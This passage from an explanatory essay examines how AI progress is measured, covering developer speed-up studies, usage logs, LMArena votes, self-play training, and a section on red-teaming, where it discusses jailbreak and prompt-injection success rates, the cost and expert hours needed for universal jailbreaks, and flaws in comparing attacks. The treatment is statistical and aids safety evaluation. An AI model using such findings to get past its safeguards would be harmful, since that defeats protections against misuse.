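where s is the submitted share of the work, measured in hours by hand. METR's experiment estimates only the first of the two savings. Suppose the new developers withheld a tenth of their work and AI would have cut it from 20 hours to two, as in the developer's example. Their 4% saving would then become about 13%. If they withheld a fifth, it would become 21%. METR thinks that withholding affected only a minority of tasks, which limits the bias, but expects it to grow as models improve.

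METR considers its estimates of AI speedup likely to be a lower bound. That conclusion depends on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up, and in the first experiment they misjudged even whether AI helped. If they withheld tasks because AI makes them more pleasant rather than faster, the time savings missing from the estimates could be small.

An outside reanalysis of METR's published data gives a little support to the developers' judgment. AI saved 12% of the time on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten by at least an hour and 5% on the rest, for an overall saving of 6%. But the analyst chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a large difference, and did not estimate the uncertainty. The estimated overall saving rises to about 20% if half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the most favorable ones in the data. The true saving could be higher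 still, because the withheld tasks may be unlike any that the developers submitted.

Some selection also happened after the coin toss. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, the no-AI tasks left in the data were easier than the full set, which made AI look less useful than it was. Other developers found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent (a model that carries out a many-step job by itself) was running.

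### Other ways to measure the gain

METR proposed shorter experiments, possibly with higher pay, along with questionnaires, records of ordinary use, and tests of AI agents working alone. It also considered randomly assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but those who rely on AI would have more reason not to take part. Its last proposal was to give everyone the same task.

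METR (2026) tried using records of ordinary work, with 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each job without AI. The estimated time was 1.5 to 13 times what the staff had spent, depending on the person.

METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the true gain. People use a coding agent where they expect it to help, and spend the rest of the day on other things. Someone who works four times as fast for half the day and at normal speed for the other half is 2.5 times as productive overall. The language model also gave longer estimates than people did for most of the 34 jobs METR checked.

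Epoch AI, a research group, applied the same method to code that developers had merged into OpenAI's public Codex project. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Using only merged code excludes abandoned attempts, but the time estimates still come from models.

Another difficulty is that people change what they do once AI speeds up some tasks. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours writing four code changes. If AI halves the time a code change takes and the engineer still divides the day evenly, they finish four documents and eight code changes. The old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a gain of 33%, while the new day's work takes eight hours with AI instead of 12, a gain of 50%.

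If the engineer divides the day sensibly, the gain in value lies between those figures, and exactly where depends on how well extra code can substitute for documents. The same ambiguity appeared in the example of easy and hard tasks, where the system improved by eight points on the old mix and fourteen on the new one. The gap between the two figures widens as AI improves. If a code change had taken five hours without AI and one hour with it, the gain would be 67% on the old tasks and 200% on the new ones. The extreme case is what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", low-value jobs that people do only because AI has made them quick.

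METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the first experiment. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong views about AI.

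Anthropic reported that its staff merge eight times as much code a day as they did in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. His inference assumes the code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

METR has also looked at how fast a whole company improves its models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how they analyzed the benchmarks. Employees can't distort this measure by choosing which of their own tasks to submit. But outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic redacted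 most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot in which all participants had eight hours of active work to make the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

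This design removes the choice of tasks, and nobody has to work without AI, so people who depend on it have less reason to refuse to take part. But the design only compares two models, so it can't show how much either one helps compared with working by hand. It also covers only one task, and the gain may be quite different on others.

### More valuable work and more success

Companies that sell AI tools can see how people's tasks change outside an experiment. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Over that period, the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. Debugging fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while data analysis and writing together doubled to about 20%. In sessions that produced code, success rates rose for people in software jobs and for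 everyone else.

If more valuable tasks are also harder, the response ratio was between 0 and 1, so the raw success rate understated progress but still showed some of it. But value is only a loose guide to difficulty, because a long routine job can cost more than a short difficult one. The increase in value was not just a shift from one kind of work to another, since value rose by 32% within debugging sessions and by 43% within sessions spent building something new.

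Debugging's share of sessions may have fallen because newer models write fewer bugs, or because people found other uses for the tool. The fall could also change the overall success rate. If debugging sessions had a success rate ten percentage points lower than other sessions, a drop in their share from 33% to 19% would raise the overall rate by 1.4 points even if the model had not improved.

These results depend on a language model's judgment, because Anthropic doesn't observe whether the work proved useful. A model reads each transcript and estimates what the job would cost on a freelance marketplace. Anthropic calibrated these prices against real job postings but considers them too coarse to treat as dollar amounts. A model also judges whether the user succeeded. Sessions by users with intermediate or higher expertise were at least partly successful 91% to 92% of the time, but only 28%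 to 33% met the strictest standard, which requires firm evidence such as passing tests or code the user committed to the project.

Even passing tests is weaker evidence than it sounds. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI agents' code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems.

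A judge's errors distort a trend little if they stay the same, but they may change as models improve. Suppose the true success rate stays at 60%, and the judge labels every success correctly but mistakes a fifth of the failures for successes, giving a measured rate of 68%. If newer models' failures look more like successes and the judge mislabels two-fifths of them, the measured rate rises to 76% even though nothing has improved. The estimated value could rise for a similar reason, since a long transcript full of polished code may look both more valuable and more successful than it is.

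Anthropic compared some of the model's labels with automatic records and found code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labeled as creating or modifying code. This supports the classification of the work but not the judgments of success. Anthropic also found that its classifiers agreed with a stronger model on most sessions, but two models can make the same mistake. A better check would be to ask a random sample of users, some weeks later, whether they had kept the result.

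Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also examined success at a given level of difficulty, using sessions from the company's own staff. Claude sorted internal Claude Code sessions into four levels of complexity and judged whether each task succeeded. From August to December 2025, the success rate on the hardest level doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The gain in ability that a doubling represents depends on the starting rate. An increase from 20% to 40% is a gain of about 1 in log-odds, while one from 40% to 80% is a gain of about 1.8.

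Looking only at the hardest tasks should keep changes in the mix of tasks from distorting the trend, but Claude rated difficulty after seeing how the work went. A task that a good model finishes smoothly may look easier than it was. As models improve, such tasks would drop out of the hardest level, and the measured success rate at that level would rise less than it should. Grouping hospitals by an infection rate that treatment had already affected creates the same problem. A lenient judge would have the opposite effect, so it's unclear whether the measured doubling is too large or too small. Rating each task from the user's first request would avoid this bias in the difficulty ratings, as the forecasts in METR's experiments did.

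The longest stretches of work in Claude Code also suggest that users adapt gradually. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of the longest one in a thousand stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Anthropic notes that this length grew smoothly, even when new models came out. That fits the Cursor study, in which developers took four to six weeks to move on to harder work. The median stretch stayed at about 45 seconds, probably in part because many inexperienced users were joining.

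New users can also make the average task easier. Anthropic (2026) found that experienced users attempt more valuable tasks and succeed more often. But PPC Land reports that on the Claude.ai website, the average value of a task, measured by the hourly wage of people who do such work, fell from $49.30 in January 2025 to $47.90 in February 2026. A Super Bowl advertising campaign had brought in many casual users, who asked about sports results, the weather and similar topics. A company that looked only at its overall success rate could mistake a shift to easier tasks for an improvement in its model.

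### Two hours or nineteen

METR's developer experiment was missing tasks that people especially wanted AI for, which made AI look less useful. Usage records are missing tasks that people never gave AI because they expected it to fail, so the same preference about which tasks to give AI makes it look more capable there.

The second error may explain part of the gap Anthropic found between Claude Sonnet 4.5's success in METR's fixed tests and in ordinary use. In METR's tests, the model succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person two hours without AI. In ordinary use, it succeeded half the time on tasks of 3.5 hours through the programming interface (API) and 19 hours on Claude.ai, also measured by how long a person would take without AI.

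The API figure helps separate the effect of users' choice of tasks from the effect of splitting jobs up and correcting mistakes. Anthropic analyzed API traffic as single requests and answers, so users could not correct the model within the exchange the judge saw. Going back and forth with the model therefore can't explain much of the gap between 2 and 3.5 hours, although some requests came from the middle of longer jobs. The rest of the gap could come from users' choice of tasks, from differences between METR's software tasks and what businesses ask for, or from a lenient judge.

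A small error by the judge would be enough to explain the difference between the API data and METR's result. In the API data, success falls from around 60% on tasks of under an hour to 50% at 3.5 hours, or about three percentage points an hour. If the judge overestimated success by five points at every task length, the true 50% point would be about two hours, the same as METR's.

The website figure is even more sensitive, because success there falls much more slowly with task length. Anthropic extended a straight line to estimate that success falls to 50% at 19 hours, but the average task on Claude.ai would take a person only 3.1 hours and has a success rate of 67%. Between those two points, success probably falls by only about one percentage point an hour, so the same five-point error would move the 50% point by about five hours.

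Users' choices may partly explain why the line is so flat. A failed five-minute request wastes little time, so people will try almost anything that short. They are more likely to consider whether an AI can do a two-day job before taking the time to explain it. The long tasks in the records would then be unusually easy for their length, and the success rate on them would be weak evidence of how well AI would do on other two-day tasks.

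Splitting a job into steps that the user can check can also greatly increase how often the model succeeds. Suppose a job has ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. If a single mistake ruins the job, the model completes it about 35% of the time. If the user notices each mistake and the model gets a second try with the same chance of success, that rises to about 90%. The model is equally capable in both cases, but the higher success rate depends partly on the user's checking.

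The 19-hour figure is closer to what people experience when they choose and supervise the work, and the two-hour figure is a better guide to what the model can do alone on software tasks that someone else has chosen. Anthropic also warns that a better model might not improve the results in its usage data, because users may respond with harder versions of similar tasks.

### Two models, one prompt

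LMArena, a website that ranks AI models by public vote, also lets its users decide what to ask, and their prompts have become harder. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. Both models answer the same prompt, so neither gets an easier task.

LMArena converts the votes into ratings using a model much like the logistic one, in which the log-odds that model A beats model B equal A's rating minus B's. If a harder prompt lowers the quality of both answers by the same amount, d, the difference is (A − d) − (B − d) = A − B, so the difficulty cancels. A new model therefore isn't penalized for being released after users have started asking harder questions, as it would be if LMArena ranked models by their success rates.

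But harder prompts may affect one model more than the other. In the example below, users prefer a correct answer to a wrong one and vote at random when both are right or both are wrong.

| | A answers correctly | B answers correctly | A wins the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts | 95% | 90% | 52.5% |
| Hard prompts | 50% | 20% | 65% |

On LMArena's scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds, model A leads model B by about 17 points on easy prompts and 108 on hard ones. If users moved from easy prompts to hard ones, A's lead would appear to grow even though neither model had changed. If B were better at hard prompts and A at easy ones, the same move could reverse their ranking. LMArena's separate ranking for hard prompts reduces this problem as long as the difficulty of those prompts stays about the same.

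Comparing models in pairs doesn't measure absolute progress either. If every model improved by the same amount, none of the win rates would change. Older models that stay on the site unchanged can serve as reference points, but only while people keep voting on them.

Harder prompts are also harder to judge. A user who can't tell which of two proofs is correct may choose the better-written one or guess. If a quarter of the votes on hard prompts were guesses, A's share in the example would fall from 65% to 61%. Random voting always helps the weaker model, even though both models face the same prompt and the same voter.

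## Red-teaming of AI safeguards

Red-teamers pose as attackers and try to get an AI model to do something its developer has forbidden, such as helping to make a biological weapon, so that the developer can fix the weakness before a real attacker finds it. The defenses they test are called *safeguards*, and include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and running separate programs that check its inputs and outputs. A *jailbreak* is any attack that gets past these safeguards.

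Red-teamers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that get the system to do what its safeguards should prevent. The system succeeds when it resists an attack, so its success rate is 100% minus the attack success rate. Difficulty is the strength of the attack, and the system's ability is how likely it is to resist an attack of a given strength.

More capable models aren't automatically better at resisting attacks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests leading AI models, compares models' scores on a standard capability test with their robustness in a public attack competition. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute thinks robustness depends mostly on how much work developers put into safeguards.

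### New attacks and old ones

Red-teamers drop approaches that fail and repeat the ones that work, so the attack success rate can stay steady while safeguards improve. Suppose a team has ten approaches, of which four work half the time against last year's model and six never work. The developer then fixes three of the four weaknesses. If the team uses only the approaches that work, its success rate is 50% both before and after the fixes.

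| | Approaches that work half the time | Rate if testers use all ten equally | Rate if testers use only what works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 4 of 10 | 20% | 50% |
| New model | 1 of 10 | 5% | 50% |

A team that counts only the attempts it made after learning what works will report 50% both times. If it counts every attempt, the rate will be between the last two columns, depending on how quickly it stopped trying what failed.

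Developers and testers create this cycle on purpose. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, says in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back. In his 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, he described attackers and defenders as evolving together.

A fixed-task test, in which testers save a set of attacks and run it against every new model, would avoid the problem of shifting attacks. But developers can train a model against known attacks, so the success rate on the saved set can fall to nearly zero while someone with a new idea still has as good a chance as before. If the developer in the example had fixed all four weaknesses, the saved attacks would never work, but an eleventh approach still might. Keeping part of the set secret helps until the testers share their findings.

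Saved attacks can also seem to weaken when nothing has changed. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts, each with a 20% chance of success, and save the 200 that work. If they rerun those 200 on the same model, about 40 will work. The rate drops from 100% to 20% because the testers saved only the attempts that happened to succeed. Testers comparing a new model with an old one should therefore rerun the saved attacks on the old model and use that rate as the baseline.

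### When two attack success rates are comparable

Researchers also use attack success rates to compare models and attack methods. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that many such comparisons don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as a successful attack, which harmful requests are of interest and what the attacker is allowed to do. Two rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare those probabilities and if each rate measures its probability accurately. In practice, researchers need to estimate the same quantity in both cases, use requests from the same population and judge success correctly.

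Studies often estimate different quantities under the same name. Many report the share of harmful *requests* that succeed at least once, rather than the share of attempts that succeed, and they differ in how many attempts they allow for each request.

In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a new attack method had a success rate of 89% against Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for an established method. But the new method collected 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising one, while the established method collected only one. With 392 responses, even a request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

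They then repeated the new method's experiment on two Llama 2 models, collecting 49 responses to each request under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% under nearly all the settings, while the rate for the best of 49 responses varied considerably. Some settings lowered the success rate of the requests that worked most often but gave many others a small chance of success, so the average stayed about the same.

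For example, if two of ten requests always succeed and eight never do, the share that have succeeded at least once is 20% after one attempt at each and still 20% after 49. If each request instead has a 20% chance of success on every attempt, the expected share also starts at 20% but rises to almost 100% after 49 attempts.

Another study gave each of 17 attack methods about 50 attempts per request, but its baseline sent the original request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent that study's 160 original requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, and 83% of them succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but most of the methods may have been no better than asking repeatedly.

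The same 160 requests also illustrate the problem of population. They were supposed to break AI companies' rules, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The original study had reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models in the political category. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two plainly allowed requests, which a model can answer without failing.

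Whether safeguards seem to have improved can depend on which harmful requests are tested. In the AI Security Institute's tests, the same model took five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and ten minutes for another kind of request. Davies says this is why a model can look robust in its system card and then produce toxic output for people on Twitter soon after its release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, also has mixed results. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. But it was Anthropic's most robust model so far on an external test of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else.

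### Errors in judging success

Someone also has to decide whether each attack succeeded, and that judge is often another AI model. If it catches a share c of the real successes and wrongly flags a share w of the failures, then on average

measured rate = c × true rate + w × (1 − true rate)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time about each, but the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. For the first system, the judge counts 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed attacks as successes. For the second, it counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed attacks as successes. Using the same judge for both systems therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, even if it is equally accurate on both.

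The choice of judge can also reverse the ranking of two systems. In one set of results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, the measured attack success rate with a rule-based judge was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a judge based on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% and 36%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack method. Readers can then use c and w to solve the equation for the true rate.

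False alarms distort the measured attack success rate more as safeguards improve. Suppose the judge catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 5% of failed ones. If the true success rate falls from 10% to 1%, the measured rate falls only from 13.5% to 5.9%. The tenfold improvement looks like little more than a halving because most of the "successes" in the second test are false alarms.

### How the number of attempts changes the rate

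If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If each attempt to get past a safeguard has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. If the developer cuts the chance per attempt to 0.1% and attackers respond by trying ten times as often, the chance of at least one success is still 63%. A tester who reports only whether the attackers eventually got through would miss the tenfold improvement in the safeguards.

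Attempts to attack a real system are rarely independent. VentureBeat reports prompt-injection results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of ten would have succeeded about 86% of the time. Some situations must therefore have been much harder to attack than others, and repeating an attack in those situations helped little.

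Testers need to measure the attack success rate at several numbers of attempts, as Anthropic did, because extrapolating from the single-attempt rate would have made the model look almost certain to fail within 200 attempts. The extra safeguards lowered the rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, a drop of about 1.0 in log-odds. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts worked, even without the extra safeguards.

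### Expert time as a measure of robustness

Since persistent testers can nearly always get through safeguards, it may be more useful to measure how much work they need. The AI Security Institute did this with two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Its experts tested each model for a *universal jailbreak*, an attack that works on a wide range of harmful requests, in this case about biological misuse. They needed ten minutes for the older model, using a weakness that was already public. For the newer one they needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and had to develop a new attack.

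The finished attacks worked on 98% of requests to the older model and 89% of requests to the newer one. Those rates are close partly because the experts kept working until they had an attack that succeeded on most requests. The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so a measure that records only whether experts can break a model would show no improvement.

The figure of 40 comes from one search on each of two models, so some of the difference could be luck. If the chance of finding a jailbreak were the same every hour for both models, the second search would take at least 40 times as long as the first in about one of every 41 pairs of searches. So luck probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but the typical ratio could be well below or well above 40. Times also differed widely in the institute's other comparisons, with 30 minutes and five hours for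 two recent models from different companies, and 20 minutes for a model whose weights anyone could download.

The New York Times reported that in spring 2026 the institute's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Safeguards may still have improved since the seven-hour result, because the two tests covered different kinds of misuse and the team may have become faster, as it had also been using automated tools.

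*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cybersecurity. The researchers built a program that combines known types of attack, ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models, and estimated the cost to an attacker using the program. For Grok 4.5, a jailbreak that worked in every domain cost $58, and one for cybersecurity alone cost $24. A universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost under $300. The researchers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

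Using a single program makes the comparison fairer because fatigue and preference for a particular model don't affect it. But the researchers had it imitate a low-effort attacker. For some models, adding an expert who could learn from the early results led to about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

### When testers learn or get better tools

The time experts need to break a model's safeguards depends on their skill as well as on the safeguards. Suppose a new model takes seven hours to break, as last year's did, but the testers have become four times as fast. With last year's skills, they would have needed 28 hours. The safeguards have therefore improved a great deal, even though the measured time is unchanged.

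One way to measure testers' progress is to keep last year's model as an *anchor*, a fixed reference that makes results from different years comparable. If breaking it took seven hours last year and takes an hour and three-quarters now, testers have become four times as fast. But they must not already know how to break it. A tester who remembers last year's jailbreak, or can look it up online, will finish in minutes and make testers' skills seem to have improved more than they have. The calculation also assumes that better skills help equally against last year's model and this year's.

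Better tools can replace hours of work with computing costs, so testers need to record both. They can combine the two in dollars, but the total will fall if computing gets cheaper, even if the safeguards and the attack stay the same.

Researchers would also need an instrumental variable, as with police numbers, to convert extra effort into units of ability. Without one, if a search takes 40 times as much expert time, they can't conclude that the model is 40 times as safe.

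### Tests that end without a break

Testers sometimes run out of time before they find a jailbreak. The time they spent is then a lower limit on how long the search would have taken, a result statisticians call *censored*. Excluding these tests removes the strongest safeguards from the data.

Suppose testers spend up to ten hours on each of five older models and five newer ones.

| | Hours until a break | Tests stopped at 10 hours | Average of finished tests | Total hours per break |
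|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models | 2, 5, 8 | 2 | 5.0 | 11.7 |
| Newer models | 4, 9 | 3 | 6.5 | 21.5 |

The average time for the finished tests rises by less than a third, and it could never exceed ten hours however strong the safeguards became. The last column divides all the hours, including those that produced no break, by the number of breaks. This figure rises by more than four-fifths. It is the standard estimate of the average search time if the chance of finding a jailbreak is the same in every hour, but it is very rough with so few breaks.

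If no test ends in a break, researchers can only set a lower limit on the average time needed to find one. Under the same assumption, after 30 hours without success they can say with 95% confidence that the average search takes at least about ten hours. The limit is only a third of the time spent because an unlucky tester can easily search for longer than average.

These estimates are more reliable if testers decide in advance when to stop. A tester who gives up after running out of ideas probably had little chance of succeeding in the next hour, so assuming a constant chance of success would underestimate the remaining work. Stopping at the first success also loses information, because once the developer fixes that weakness, the next one might take ten minutes or several weeks to find. In FAR.AI's test, the two weakest models had hundreds of reliable jailbreaks, so fixing one would have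 made little difference.

A lower limit also applies only to the kind of search that produced it. GPT-5.6 Sol held up in FAR.AI's test, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a jailbreak that got it to help with cyberattacks. The same article says that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak for a narrow set of cyber tasks. An attack that narrow might not have counted as universal under FAR.AI's rule.

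### The same rate with a different risk

An attack success rate does not measure how many people try an attack or how much damage each success does. If the rate stays at 1% while the model becomes able to help with much more destructive attacks, the risk has risen. Anthropic took this into account with Claude Fable 5.1, which had greater cyber capabilities than earlier models. Although its testers had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the company chose a wider safety margin, so its filters continued to block some harmless requests.

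The number of people able to carry out an attack can also change without affecting its success rate. Suppose an attack works 90% of the time but takes an expert 40 hours to develop, and only a few hundred people have the skill. If one of them posts the finished attack online, anyone can copy it, but a red team that tests it again will still find that it works 90% of the time. The number of capable attackers can also fall while the rate stays the same. The AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts' seven hours to develop a similar attack, so the newer model's safeguards may have stopped many amateurs even though the experts still got through. The extra seven hours would make little difference to a well-funded group that can spend months on the problem.

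Attackers can also switch to the model with the weakest safeguards. If Grok 4.5 could give them the help they want, it would make little difference to them whether breaking Claude Fable 5 costs $14,000 or $140,000. Stronger safeguards on one model therefore reduce the risk most when attackers can't do the same damage with another model. The institute thinks stronger safeguards can still give governments and companies time to prepare, because weaker or less protected models take a while to catch up.

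A successful jailbreak may also do no harm. The institute reports that a model complied with 89% of harmful requests, but warns that this doesn't measure whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them. A model could comply with every request but give useless instructions, and the attack success rate would be the same if a later version gave correct ones.

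## Training systems that generate harder tasks as a model improves

A chess program that plays against an equally strong copy of itself scores 50% on average, however good it gets. Some AI developers now train language models by similar *self-play*. One model, the *challenger*, writes tasks, and another, the *solver*, attempts them. Both learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The solver earns points for correct answers, and the challenger earns points for tasks that the solver finds hard.

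In self-play, the designers program how tasks change in response to the solver's success, and they can sometimes predict the solver's success rate before training starts. Red-teamers and users decide for themselves how to respond to a system's success, so researchers have to estimate how strong their response was.

### A success rate chosen in advance

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained one model as both challenger and solver on real software. The challenger breaks a working program and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug. The solver sees what the original tests required and has to repair the program so that it passes those tests. It usually makes eight attempts at each bug.

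Suppose s is the share of those attempts that succeed. A simple way to reward the challenger is

r(s) = s^a × (1 − s)^b

where a and b are positive numbers that the designer chooses. The reward is zero for a task that the solver always or never completes. It is highest where the slope of its logarithm, a/s − b/(1 − s), is zero, which gives s = a/(a + b). If a and b are equal, the challenger does best with tasks that the solver completes 50% of the time. If a is 1 and b is 4, the target is 20%. These targets are approximate when s comes from only a few attempts.

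Wei and colleagues used a slightly different rule. A valid bug earns the challenger 1 − 1.8s if some attempts fix it and others don't, and −0.8 if all or none do. This seems to favor bugs that the solver almost never fixes, but eight attempts at such a bug would usually all fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected reward is

1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)^8

This is highest when p is about 26%, close to the roughly 20% that Wei and colleagues give. With 16 attempts per bug, the best target would be 17%. A designer who changed only the number of attempts could therefore lower the solver's success rate without changing its ability.

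If a challenger always hits its target success rate, the solver's success rate doesn't rise as the solver improves, which is a response ratio of 1. A success rate above the target suggests that the challenger hasn't caught up with the solver, but it doesn't measure how able the solver is.

In practice, a challenger can miss the solve rate that would earn it the most reward. When Wei and colleagues rewarded the challenger only for producing valid bugs, whatever their solve rate, the model learned almost as well as when the reward depended on solve rate. They suspect that the challenger learns little about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy number. The expected reward is also nearly flat around its peak, at 0.34 for a solve rate of 20%, 0.37 for 26% and 0.36 for 30%, so the challenger gains little by hitting the best rate exactly.

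Wei and colleagues measured the model's progress on two benchmarks with fixed tasks made from real software problems. Its success rate rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The typical standard error on SWE-bench Verified is about two points, so the gain there is unlikely to be noise. The benchmark problems come with descriptions in ordinary language, while the training bugs came only with tests to pass, so what the model learned carried over to a different kind of task.

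### Training scores that point the wrong way

In *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), the challenger starts with an answer, searches a collection of documents, and writes a question that leads to that answer. The solver then searches for the answer. The challenger's reward is the share of the solver's attempts that fail, so it doesn't target a success rate between 0% and 100%. The solver's actual success rate depends on how quickly each side learns and on a check that removes faulty questions.

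Lu and colleagues compared this with training the solver against a challenger that did not learn.

| | Solver's reward during training | Average score on seven fixed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 41.5 |
| Only the solver learns | Levels off near 0.9 | 44.2 |
| Both learn | Rises, then dips slightly | 49.5 |

Lu and colleagues interpret the dip as evidence that the challenger had learned to write harder questions. The fixed tests partly support this. The jointly trained model kept its gains on the two tests they followed throughout training, so the dip was not a general decline in ability. The model trained against the unchanging challenger improved on those two tests and then got worse, while its training reward stayed high. It had probably become too specialized in that challenger's questions.

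But the fixed tests don't show why the later questions had a lower success rate. Those questions could have been harder, or more of them could have been ambiguous or wrong. A more direct check would be to save questions from early and late in training, give both sets to the same unchanged solver, and have people look for faults in the ones it misses.

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a newer system, shows the same contrast more clearly. It applies self-play to open-ended tasks such as planning and writing summaries. A frozen copy of the starting model writes criteria for each task and scores answers by the share of criteria they meet. The challenger's reward is highest when the solver's average score is 0.5. The results below are for Qwen3-8B, a small open model that averaged 37.7 on the fixed tests before training.

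| | Training score | Fixed tests after round 1 | Fixed tests after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both learn | 0.53, 0.50, 0.48 | 39.7 | 43.1 |
| Challenger stops learning after round 1 | Rises to 0.71 | 39.7 | 40.5 |

Anyone who chose between these models by their training scores would pick the weaker one. The challenger's tasks stopped getting harder once it stopped learning, so the rise to 0.71 reflects real improvement at that kind of task. But the solver was training on those tasks, and little of the improvement carried over to the eight separate tests. A success rate is easier to interpret when the tasks stop adapting to the solver, but they can still be a poor sample of what the model should be able to do.

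### The Red Queen effect

Researchers who simulate evolution have known about this problem for decades. In a typical experiment, predators and prey evolve together, so a predator's score depends on how well it catches prey that are also improving. The biologist Leigh Van Valen described the natural version in 1973, after finding that groups of species do not become less likely to go extinct over time. He suggested that whenever one species improves, it makes life harder for the others. He called this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

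In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a way to detect hidden progress in simulations where opponents, such as predators and prey, evolve together. After a simulation ends, the best individual from each generation is tested against the best opponent from its own generation and every earlier one. If the latest predators catch old prey more easily than they catch current prey, the prey have improved. If they also catch old prey more easily than earlier predators did, the predators have improved too.

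Beating older opponents still doesn't guarantee general improvement. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, distinguish three kinds of progress:

- *Local progress* is improvement against current opponents.
- *Historical progress* is improvement against earlier opponents.
- *Global progress* is improvement against opponents in general, including new ones.

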